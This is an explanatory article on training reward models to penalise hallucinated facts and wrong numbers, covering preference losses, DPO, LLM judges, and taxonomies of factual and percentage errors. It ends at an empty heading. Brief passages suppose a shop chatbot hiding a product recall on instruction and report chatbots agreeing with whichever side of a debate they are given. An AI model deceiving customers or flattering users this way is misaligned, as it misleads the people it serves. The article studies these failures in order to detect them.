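# Teaching reward models to penalise hallucinated facts and wrong numbers

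## How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and returns a number rating the answer's quality. Companies use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The technique comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes it as now one of several stages in training leading models.

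A reward model should catch two kinds of mistake that language models make on factual questions. A hallucinated fact is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the evidence. A numerical error is a wrong figure, such as 21% where the evidence gives 12%. If the reward model scores answers with these mistakes above correct ones, training the language model on those scores makes the mistakes more common.

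A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. Suppose that after "Exports fell by" the model gives the correct figure, 12%, a probability of 0.6 and a wrong figure, 21%, a probability of 0.3. Out of ten runs, about six will state 12% and three will state 21%, in equally fluent sentences. Training changes these probabilities. Papers call the model being trained the policy, but "answering model" is a plainer name.

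### From pairs to a score

A preference pair is one question with two answers, a better one (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which the answering model writes both answers and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Labels can also come from a language model with grading instructions, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, or from an automatic check against a known answer. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because a labeller may prefer it for sounding confident, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

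Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number. They read that number at the last token, when the network has processed the whole answer. The standard design therefore gives one score per answer, however many statements the answer contains. Scoring individual claims requires a different design.

The formula that connects scores to preferences is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is *i*'s strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score *r*, then for a question *x*, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the formula becomes

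$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the last bracket is the reward margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The formula uses only this difference, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question does not change any of the probabilities. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not show that an answer is true.

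Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair, this amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

and the full objective averages this over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, which is accurate and takes away some of the mystery. The data sets are large. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, trained their own on two collections of about 80,000 and 270,000 pairs. Common practice is to go through the data only once, for fear of overfitting, though eight of the eighteen best models they list had two passes.

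### One pair, worked through

For a question about how far exports fell last year, a reward model might currently give 1.2 to the correct answer, 12%, and 0.9 to a wrong answer, 21%. The reward margin is 0.3, so the implied probability that the correct answer is better is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57, only slightly above chance. The loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55.

The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.57), or about −0.43, with respect to the chosen score and +0.43 with respect to the rejected score. Training steps against the slope, so it pushes the 12% answer's score up and the 21% answer's score down with equal force. If the two scores could move freely, a step of size 0.1 would take them to about 1.24 and 0.86, which would raise the probability to 0.60 and lower the loss to 0.52.

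A real network uses the same weights to score every answer, so a training step that changes them also shifts the scores of thousands of other answers. Developers want this because what the model learns has to apply to questions outside the training data.

The force of the push depends on how wrong the current ordering is:

| Reward margin | Implied probability | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
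| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The table doesn't include the size of the factual mistake. A pair that compares 12% with 12.1% gets the same loss and push as a pair that compares 12% with 90% if their margins are equal. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to supply the missing information by subtracting from the margin a term that was larger when labellers had expressed a stronger preference. In Lambert's example, pairing an answer graded 5 with one graded 2 gives a term of 3. Subtracting 3 from the margin of the exports pair would raise the loss from 0.55 to about 2.8 and the push from 0.43 to 0.94. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains from it, and it never became standard.

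### What the loss leaves out

The loss also contains no information about why the labeller preferred one answer. Suppose the 21% answer opened with a cheerful greeting and the 12% answer did not. The reward model can reduce the loss on this pair just as much by learning to mark down greetings as by learning to mark down the wrong figure. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as a compression problem, because the labeller weighs correctness, clarity, politeness and more, but the reward model receives only which answer won.

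A reward model needs other pairs to learn whether the figure or the tone decided a comparison. In a hundred pairs, for example, the answer with the right export figure might always win, while the cheerful answer loses sixty times and wins forty. A rule that prefers the right figure orders all hundred pairs correctly, and a rule that prefers the less cheerful answer orders only sixty, so training favours the rule about figures. If the cheerful answer won only twice, the rule about tone would be right 98 times. It is also much easier to learn, because the model can recognise a greeting without knowing anything about exports.

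*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) formalises this distinction between attributes that cause a preference and spurious ones that merely accompany it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) deliberately adds a spurious attribute to its training data. In each pair, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful, and the experimenters insert small blue diamonds into the text. The safe answer gets more diamonds in 95% of pairs, and a coin toss decides the rest, so a model that only counted diamonds would order 97.5% of the pairs correctly. The paper proposes adding tied pairs, which show the same safe answer with and without its diamonds and label both versions as equally good. A model that rewards diamonds gets those pairs wrong. The same logic applies to figures, because when two answers differ only in a percentage, the reward model can learn only from that difference.

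### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n* selection, which leaves the answering model's weights unchanged. The answering model writes *n* answers to a question, the reward model scores each of them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per question on seven benchmarks. A reward model's average score on their test suite had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its selections, and the factual accuracy section was the best predictor of the suite's six parts. If all 16 answers contain the same wrong figure, such as 21%, the reward model can't select a correct one.

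Reinforcement learning changes the answering model itself. The model writes answers to a stream of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

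Here π is the answering model being trained, and the first term is the average score of its answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average over the same answers of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. It is zero when the model's probabilities have not changed. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the answering model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

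The exact solution to this objective is an answering model that multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For the exports pair, the odds of writing the 12% answer over the 21% answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.3/\beta}$. That factor is about 20 with β = 0.1 and about 400 with β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main reinforcement learning runs. Real training only approximates this solution, but small scoring errors still matter a lot, because if the reward model had swapped the two scores, the same factor would favour the 21% answer.

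A high score on the test suite was also a less reliable sign that a reward model would work well in reinforcement learning than in selection. In 17 reinforcement learning runs by Malik and colleagues, all the decent reward models led to about equally good answering models, but some of the top scorers on the test suite did badly. Those reward models had been built from a different starting model than the answering models they were training.

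Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around. If the ideal answering model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the ideal answering model: each equals β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability over its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the margin. Write $\rho_c$ for the chosen answer's new probability divided by its starting probability, and $\rho_r$ for the same ratio of the rejected answer. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss then gives

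$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_c - \beta \log \rho_r\big).$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it makes larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the 12% answer and halves that of the 21% answer. The margin is then 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14 and the loss is about 0.63. But the loss is the same if the probability of the 12% answer falls to 0.8 of its starting value and that of the 21% answer falls to 0.2 of its starting value. Both answers are then less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, perhaps one that says 15%. Lambert calls this preference displacement and reports that its practical effect is not well understood.

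The other suspected weakness of DPO is that its pairs are fixed in advance, often written by earlier or different models, so the answering model gets no feedback on its current mistakes. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compare DPO fairly directly with reinforcement learning in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They scored answers by the share of claims that retrieved documents supported, and used that score both to build DPO pairs and as the reward in reinforcement learning. False claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 66.9% with DPO and to 51.7% with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning also led to a drop of 22.8% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general answer quality.

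### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask an existing language model to grade answers, without training it on pairs. They give it instructions, the question and one or two answers, and it writes a short assessment followed by a verdict. A trained reward model learns its criteria from thousands of labels and returns only a number, whereas developers can tell a prompted judge to check every figure and ignore the tone, and can read the reasons it gives. The judge may not follow those instructions, however, and it is slower because it has to write out its assessment token by token.

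Developers now train judges as well, so the two designs overlap. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that first lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into material ones, such as factual correctness, and immaterial ones, such as length. The judge then bases its grading criteria only on the material differences. During training, it receives a reward only if its verdict is correct, and the reward is larger when the differences it lists match a reference list more closely. The reference list supplies some of the reasons that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves out. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% on two benchmarks, against 79.6% for the best prompted judge and 79.1% for the best trained scorer in the comparison. The margin is small, and the prompted judges all date from 2024.

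Malik and colleagues tested factual accuracy by asking each system to find the one accurate answer among four. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained scorer with 8 billion parameters, reached 84.6%, ahead of two much more capable general models acting as judges, Claude Opus 4 (82.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.5%). Two language models supplied the labels for that test, so the figures measure agreement with those models as much as accuracy. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the scorer by 89.8% to 77.6%. One likely reason is that a judge can redo a calculation in writing before giving a verdict, while a scorer must produce its score in a single pass. These models date from 2025, and the general models available as judges in late 2026 are far stronger, so the gap on facts may have closed or reversed.

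## What counts as a hallucinated fact

A hallucinated fact is a false or unsupported statement that an answer presents as fact. Opinions, jokes and guesses marked as guesses don't count. Labellers comparing answers for accuracy check a summary against the document the user supplied, and an answer to an open question, such as who wrote a certain novel, against reliable sources.

### Agreement with the world and with a text

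Researchers distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied text. A statement can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but unfaithful because it contradicts the text.

A claim can fail by contradicting the evidence or by going beyond it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with summaries. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, the summary contradicts the document. If the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the claim is unsupported, because the article doesn't mention rainforests. Many papers call the first kind of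 error an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic hallucination. FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia, labels contradicted claims "refuted", unsupported claims "not enough information", and claims that the evidence backs "supported".

Suppose the text about Google gives 2001 as the founding year and mentions no place. Five possible statements then come out as follows:

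| Statement in the answer | Judged by the text | Judged by the world |
|---|---|---|
| Google began in 2001 | Supported | False |
| Google began in 1998 | Contradicted | True |
| Google began in 2004 | Contradicted | False |
| Google began in California | Unsupported | True |
| Google began in Texas | Unsupported | False |

A reward model for summaries should accept only the 2001 statement, while one for open questions should accept 1998 and California. An answer can meet both standards by giving the text's date and adding that the correct date is 1998.

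Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" should cover both factuality errors and faithfulness errors. Two surveys, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) and *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), include both. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows researchers who keep factuality separate, on the grounds that judging it requires an outside authority, whereas hallucination is a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) also separates hallucination from factuality, and defines extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data.

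Defining a hallucination as a claim inconsistent with the model's training data is useful for research into why a model went wrong. It is less useful for a reward model, which normally has no access to the answering model's training data. The definition also would not count falsehoods copied accurately from that data. The broader definition of a hallucination as a false or unsupported claim avoids both problems.

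### Related faults

A reward model should penalise a popular misconception, such as the belief that the colour red enrages bulls, as it would an invented fact. The chatbot probably learned the misconception from people, but repeating it still misinforms the user. Chatbots that search the web can also pick up false stories that are already circulating. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025 tests.

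Benchmarks differ on whether outdated facts count as hallucinations. *HalluLens* does not count a statement as a hallucination if the world has changed since training, whereas HaluEval 2.0 makes outdatedness one of its six types of hallucination. A reward model should judge a claim by the date of the question. During the 2024 British election campaign, a chatbot put the threshold for declaring donations to parties at £7,500, although it had risen to £11,180 the previous November, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. Presenting an old figure as current deserves the same penalty as any other false claim, but "the threshold was £7,500 in early 2023" is correct. Developers therefore need to store a date with each preference pair, or labels that were right when people wrote them will become wrong.

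Some errors come from a false premise in the question. The consumer organisation Which? tested chatbots with a question that assumed an annual allowance of £25,000 for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account in Britain, when the limit was £20,000. An answer that explains how to split the £25,000 accepts that premise, even if it never states that the allowance is £25,000. The reward model should penalise this answer as it would one that stated the wrong allowance, so it has to check what an answer assumes as well as what it states.

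A lie differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a recall notice among its documents but tells a customer that nobody has recalled the product. It may have overlooked the notice, or it may be following an instruction to hide it. The claim is false either way, and the answer doesn't reveal the motive, so a reward model should apply the same penalty. Developers have good reason to investigate deliberate deception, but they need evidence beyond the answer to find it.

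Vagueness is a separate fault from hallucination. "Exports changed last year" may be true and still be useless to someone who asked by how much. HaluEval 2.0 counts incompleteness as hallucination, but *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) puts it in its own category because it calls for more detail rather than a correction. One expert in that study asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that bend light, and got an account of their properties. The expert remarked, "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made". A reward model should penalise that answer for not answering the question, without lowering its factuality score.

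### Common forms

Hallucinated facts often replace one name with another of the same kind. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, examined 245 of models' wrong answers to ordinary questions in Japanese. Many contained such a swap, for example Shinzo Abe for a different former prime minister. The wrong name fits the sentence as well as the right one, so the grammar and tone don't reveal the error. Human errors look somewhat different. Of 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, 23 involved a wrong character with the same pronunciation and 11 a wrong unit or period. The researchers found almost no such slips among the models' errors.

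Models also swap places and dates. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini said that a video of a September 2025 London march showed one held in May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error after Full Fact had written about it. xAI's chatbot Grok said that footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv. Grok had been asked about a post whose caption made the same false claim, so it was partly accepting a false premise (Full Fact, *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). Full Fact chose topics on which misinformation was already spreading, so its count doesn't show how often chatbots err on ordinary questions.

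Many of the 39 errors concerned whether a picture was genuine. For instance, several chatbots said an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission was real. A claim that a photograph is genuine can be checked, so it counts as a hallucinated fact when it is false, but a reward model that reads only text cannot judge it.

Invented quotations and citations are false about who said something or where. Full Fact classed as false Grok's claim that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". An invented quotation is false even if the politician holds the opinion in it, because they never said those words. In a BBC study of news answers reported by DW, the German broadcaster, 13% of quotations were altered or did not appear in the cited articles. A larger follow-up found sourcing faults in 72% of Gemini's answers and 24% of ChatGPT's, according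 to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Those figures include answers that gave no source, which is a lapse in transparency but not a hallucinated fact.

Some answers describe events that never happened. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", in which both the animal and its extinction are made up. In a real case from Full Fact's list, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins was reported to have confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

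A false detail attached to a true core is harder to spot. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study answered that it changes the direction, phase, amplitude or polarisation of light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert objected that these devices work by diffraction, which the answer left out. Chatbots can make a similar error with rules that vary by region. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules that held in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

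### Hallucinations in real conversations

Most benchmarks get their hallucinations by telling a model to write them or by asking it questions that researchers collected. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a test set, AuthenHallu, from conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. They started with one million public conversations recorded between April and August 2023. They removed unsuitable ones, including those about stories and code, grouped the rest by topic, and picked 400 English conversations in proportion to group size. Each has two questions and two answers.

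Three annotators independently labelled the same 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One of the three then labelled the other 200 alone. The three annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This suggests that even trained people with a shared definition will give a reward model inconsistent labels.

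The annotators found hallucinations in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%) and in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). Their definition was broader than the one used here. Of the 251 answers, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 conflicted with the user's input and 9 contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation. The input conflicts include answers that missed the point, such as a general introduction to amphetamine in reply to a question about how to make it. The 157 factual conflicts, about 20% of all answers, are the closest match to hallucinated facts.

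The rates varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14% |
| Humour and jokes | 0% |

The study covered 400 conversations across 24 topics, an average of about 17 per topic, so the rates for individual topics are rough. They are also out of date, because nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, and current models calculate far better. The study is more useful as a record of the kinds of mistake that occur in ordinary use than as an estimate of how common they are today.

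Ren and colleagues also asked six open models to spot the hallucinated answers without outside evidence. Gemma 3 caught the most, 72%, but the annotators found no hallucination in 46% of the answers it flagged. Newer models would probably do better.

### What experts overlook

People who know a subject well also miss some hallucinated facts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a system that retrieved passages from scientific papers and used Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, to write answers from them. A team of scientists and computing researchers analysed 68 answers and sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. Two of the scientists assessed answers about their own papers. Ten more scientists then each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers and judged the answers, first freely and then with a checklist based on the 20 patterns.

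The model often got references partly wrong, for instance by giving a real paper the wrong authors, journal or identifier. It also cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. In the free reading, only one of the ten scientists noticed an invented citation detail, because the model had got that scientist's name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such details according to the paper's table, although the paper's text names only five. By contrast, all ten spotted misinterpretations of their papers without prompting.

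The scientists always used the checklist second, so some of the gain may have come from reading the answers again. But they found few new errors of most other kinds on the second pass, which suggests that the specific questions helped. They probably missed many invented references at first because authors remember what their papers argue and see no reason to check page numbers. If the scientists had labelled preference pairs after the free reading, they would probably have accepted many answers with invented references.

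### Hard cases

Some disputed questions have no factual answer. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test with two opposing statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it was given, and Grok took the same side both times. Those are failures of balance, and a factuality score shouldn't be used to decide which side is right. It should still cover factual claims in the answer, such as whether turnout fell after a particular law. Where good sources disagree about a fact, the supported claim is that they disagree, and an answer that presents one version as settled goes beyond the evidence.

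*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* notes that whether something counts as a hallucination can depend on the task. If a user asks for a story about a Parisian Tiger, its extinction in 1885 is part of the story rather than a factual claim. If the user then asks whether the animal really existed and the model says yes, that is a hallucinated fact. A wrong date for a real battle in a historical story is also a hallucinated fact if the user asked for accurate background.

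The hardest case is a true claim for which no source can be found. Suppose an answer correctly names the baker in a small village in 1931, and the only surviving record is a private letter. The claim is unsupported under the definition, and someone checking the answer can't tell it from a lucky guess. A reward model should label unsupported claims differently from contradicted ones, so that developers can set a different penalty for each.

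A failed search, however, doesn't prove that evidence is missing. In one of the expert study's examples, the system answered that a paper did not explicitly state what type of microphone architecture its authors had developed, although the paper's purpose was to explain that architecture. A reward model that relied on the same faulty search would mark a correct description of the microphones as unsupported. It might also accept the system's false claim about the paper as a cautious abstention.

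## What counts as a wrong number or percentage

A false date or price is both a hallucinated fact and a numerical error, but figures need some rules of their own. Unlike most names, a figure can be slightly wrong. It can also be calculated, so it may be correct even if the source doesn't contain it.

Suppose a country's exports fell from $50 billion to $44 billion, a fall of 12%. Wrong figures about this can arise in six ways, and each needs a different check:

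| Origin | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembered figure | The model gives the earlier total from memory as $60 billion | Look the figure up |
| Miscopied figure | The supplied report has 12% and the answer has 21% | Compare the answer with the report |
| Slip in arithmetic | 50 − 44 = 8, so exports fell by 16% | Redo the calculation |
| Wrong formula | 6 ÷ 44, so exports fell by 13.6% | Work out which calculation the question needs |
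| Wrong unit or scale | Exports fell by $6 million | Compare units as well as digits |
| False precision | Exports fell by 12.04% | Find out how precise the original figures are |

A checker often can't tell from a wrong figure alone how the model produced it. A model could arrive at 21% by swapping two digits, giving the figure for another year or using the wrong totals, so the checker may have to test several of these possibilities.

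### Misremembered and invented figures

A chatbot that doesn't look up figures has to give them from memory. In September 2025, Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* described a Reddit user who had asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the gross domestic product (GDP) of several countries. GPT-5 gave more than $2 trillion for Poland, while the International Monetary Fund's figure was about $979 billion. The user checked the figures only because some looked far too high.

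GPT-5 may have given a real statistic with the wrong label. Economists also calculate GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, and Poland's GDP is roughly twice as large on that basis. Al-Sibai doesn't discuss this possibility. A checker would have to compare the figure's definition as well as its size. The case rests on one user's account, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 made such errors.

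Models also invent figures unprompted. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares summaries of 240 financial texts by three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. One version was unchanged, one was trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and one was trained on those plus about 2,500 examples of financial knowledge and arithmetic. Half of the texts contained no absolute figures, such as sums of money, so any such figure in their summaries was invented. The unchanged model included one in 0.8% of those summaries, the version trained only on financial writing in 96.7%, and the version trained on both sets in 90.0%.

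The trained versions often repeated the same amounts in different summaries. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the version with extra arithmetic. When a text gave the growth of a company's data-centre revenue as 142%, the trained versions reported between 11% and 14%.

Li and Liu sort invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect. A program can find sums with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", by matching a pattern. For bare quantities, such as "3.3 billion", it has to extract each number and look for it in the source. Detecting claims that imply a quantity without stating one, such as "maintained stable debt levels", requires understanding the text.

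The paper's detector made mistakes even at the easiest level. On real company reports that contained figures, it flagged 35% of the unchanged model's summaries, although the model had copied the sums correctly. The texts without figures therefore give the cleanest comparison. They also weaken the paper's conclusion that arithmetic training makes invention worse, because the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7% on texts with figures but fell slightly on texts without them.

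On 50 financial calculations, a version of the model trained only on arithmetic came within 1% of the correct result 32% of the time, while the unchanged model never did. Calculating correctly and leaving out unsupported figures are separate skills, so a reward model has to check both. Unsupported figures also appear outside finance. The experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study found that the system invented performance results and percentage differences that its source papers didn't support.

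### Copying and arithmetic

Copying errors can occur in very short tasks. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had to double the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, but it picked 1.81. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) suspect that a preference for small digits contributes to such mistakes.

The title refers to Benford's law, a pattern in many real collections of numbers, such as populations and accounts. The probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is

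$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right),$$

which gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train language models. They then built a test from seven kinds of problem, including multiplication, simple equations and number sequences, with more than 1,000 examples of each. They chose the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers. A model without a preference would therefore produce each digit about 10% of the time.

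All six open models tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up over 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were too rare. The skew towards small digits was even stronger among the first wrong digits in its incorrect answers.

To test whether a preference for small digits causes errors, researchers switched off the 0.01% of a model's units that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. In one example, the model had divided 5,856 by 366 and got 161. With those units off, it got the correct answer, 16. Across four models and four tasks, the change corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. It also made some correct answers wrong, so accuracy moved by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The preference is probably real, but it seems to explain only a small share of the errors.

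Shao and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the preference. They also didn't test reward models. A reward model built from a similar language model might be biased towards a wrong 1 over a correct 9.

### Wrong formulas and wrong units

An answer can give the wrong figure even when its arithmetic is correct. One credit-card agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any overdue amount. On a balance of $500 with nothing overdue, 2% is $10, so the minimum payment is $15. A model that answers $10 has calculated the percentage correctly but missed the "whichever is greater" condition.

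The agreement is among those that Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, used to write 1,800 questions about fees, interest and payments. They tested 11 models and examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. An answer could have more than one fault:

| Fault | Wrong answers with this fault |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rule | 35 |
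| Missed condition | 27 |
| Unnecessary steps | 9 |
| Slip in calculation | 7 |
| Misread question | 4 |

The calculation slips were mostly errors in arithmetic or in counting days, such as counting 30 days in a 31-day month. A calculator rechecking the model's sums would have caught a slip in at most 7 of the 50 answers. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the full set of that model's answers is consistent with this result. The odds of a correct answer were 74% lower when a question required a comparison, such as which of two fees was greater, with other features of the questions held constant.

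Answers with the wrong unit or scale often have the right digits. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether models give the same result when the same quantity appears in a different form. Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit questions wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. The pattern fits a model that works in a small unit and then writes the name of a larger one, such as 250 metres for 250 centimetres. A checker that compared only digits would have accepted many of these answers. The questions came from only four templates, so the error rate doesn't apply to unit conversion in general.

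Percentages have their own scale problem, because 0.5 equals 50% but 0.5% is a hundred times smaller. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists recognising equivalent forms of a number among the basic skills that language models have not reliably mastered.

### Percentages

A percentage is a share of some quantity, called the base, and most percentage errors come from using the wrong base. For a change over time, the base is the old value:

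$$\text{percentage change} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{old value}}{\text{old value}} \times 100.$$

A percentage change is measured against the starting value, so a rise from 40 to 50 is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A model that divides by the new value gets 20%, which is the correct figure for a fall from 50 to 40. Because the base changes, a rise and a fall of the same percentage don't cancel out. If a price of $100 falls by 50%, it has to rise by 100% to return to $100.

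There are two correct ways to describe a change in a percentage. If unemployment falls from 8% to 6%, it falls by 2 percentage points, or by 25%, because 2 is a quarter of 8. "Unemployment fell by 2%" is wrong, since a 2% fall from 8% would leave it at 7.84%. People often write "2%" when they mean 2 percentage points, so language models have probably seen this error many times in training.

A simple checker can also easily miss this error. A program that searches the source for the answer's figures won't find 25%, which is the correct figure. If the program instead subtracts 6 from 8, it will wrongly accept "2%". To score the claim properly, the checker has to read the unit and redo the calculation.

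A reversed ratio attaches the right number to the wrong group. Suppose 60 of a company's 80 managers are graduates, and the company employs 600 graduates in total. Then 75% of managers are graduates, but only 10% of graduates are managers. The claim "75% of graduates are managers" is wrong, even though it uses the same figure and words as the true one.

Shares of a whole should add up to 100%, give or take rounding. Three equal shares, each rounded to 33%, add up to 99%. Shares of 45%, 35% and 30% add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong unless the groups overlap. The faults that Hiray and colleagues counted add up to 164% of the 50 answers, because many answers had several faults. A reward model that penalised every total other than 100% would penalise a correct summary of their table.

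Mistakes about risk can be the most harmful. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The risk falls by 50% in relative terms and by 0.1 percentage points in absolute terms, or one stroke for every 1,000 people treated. It is correct to say that the drug halves the risk of a stroke, but saying that it prevents a stroke in 50% of patients overstates the benefit by a factor of 500. If a patient asks how likely the drug is to spare them a stroke, answering 50% is a numerical error, even if the figure appears in the study. Giving both risks, 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, avoids the confusion.

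### Rounding and tolerance

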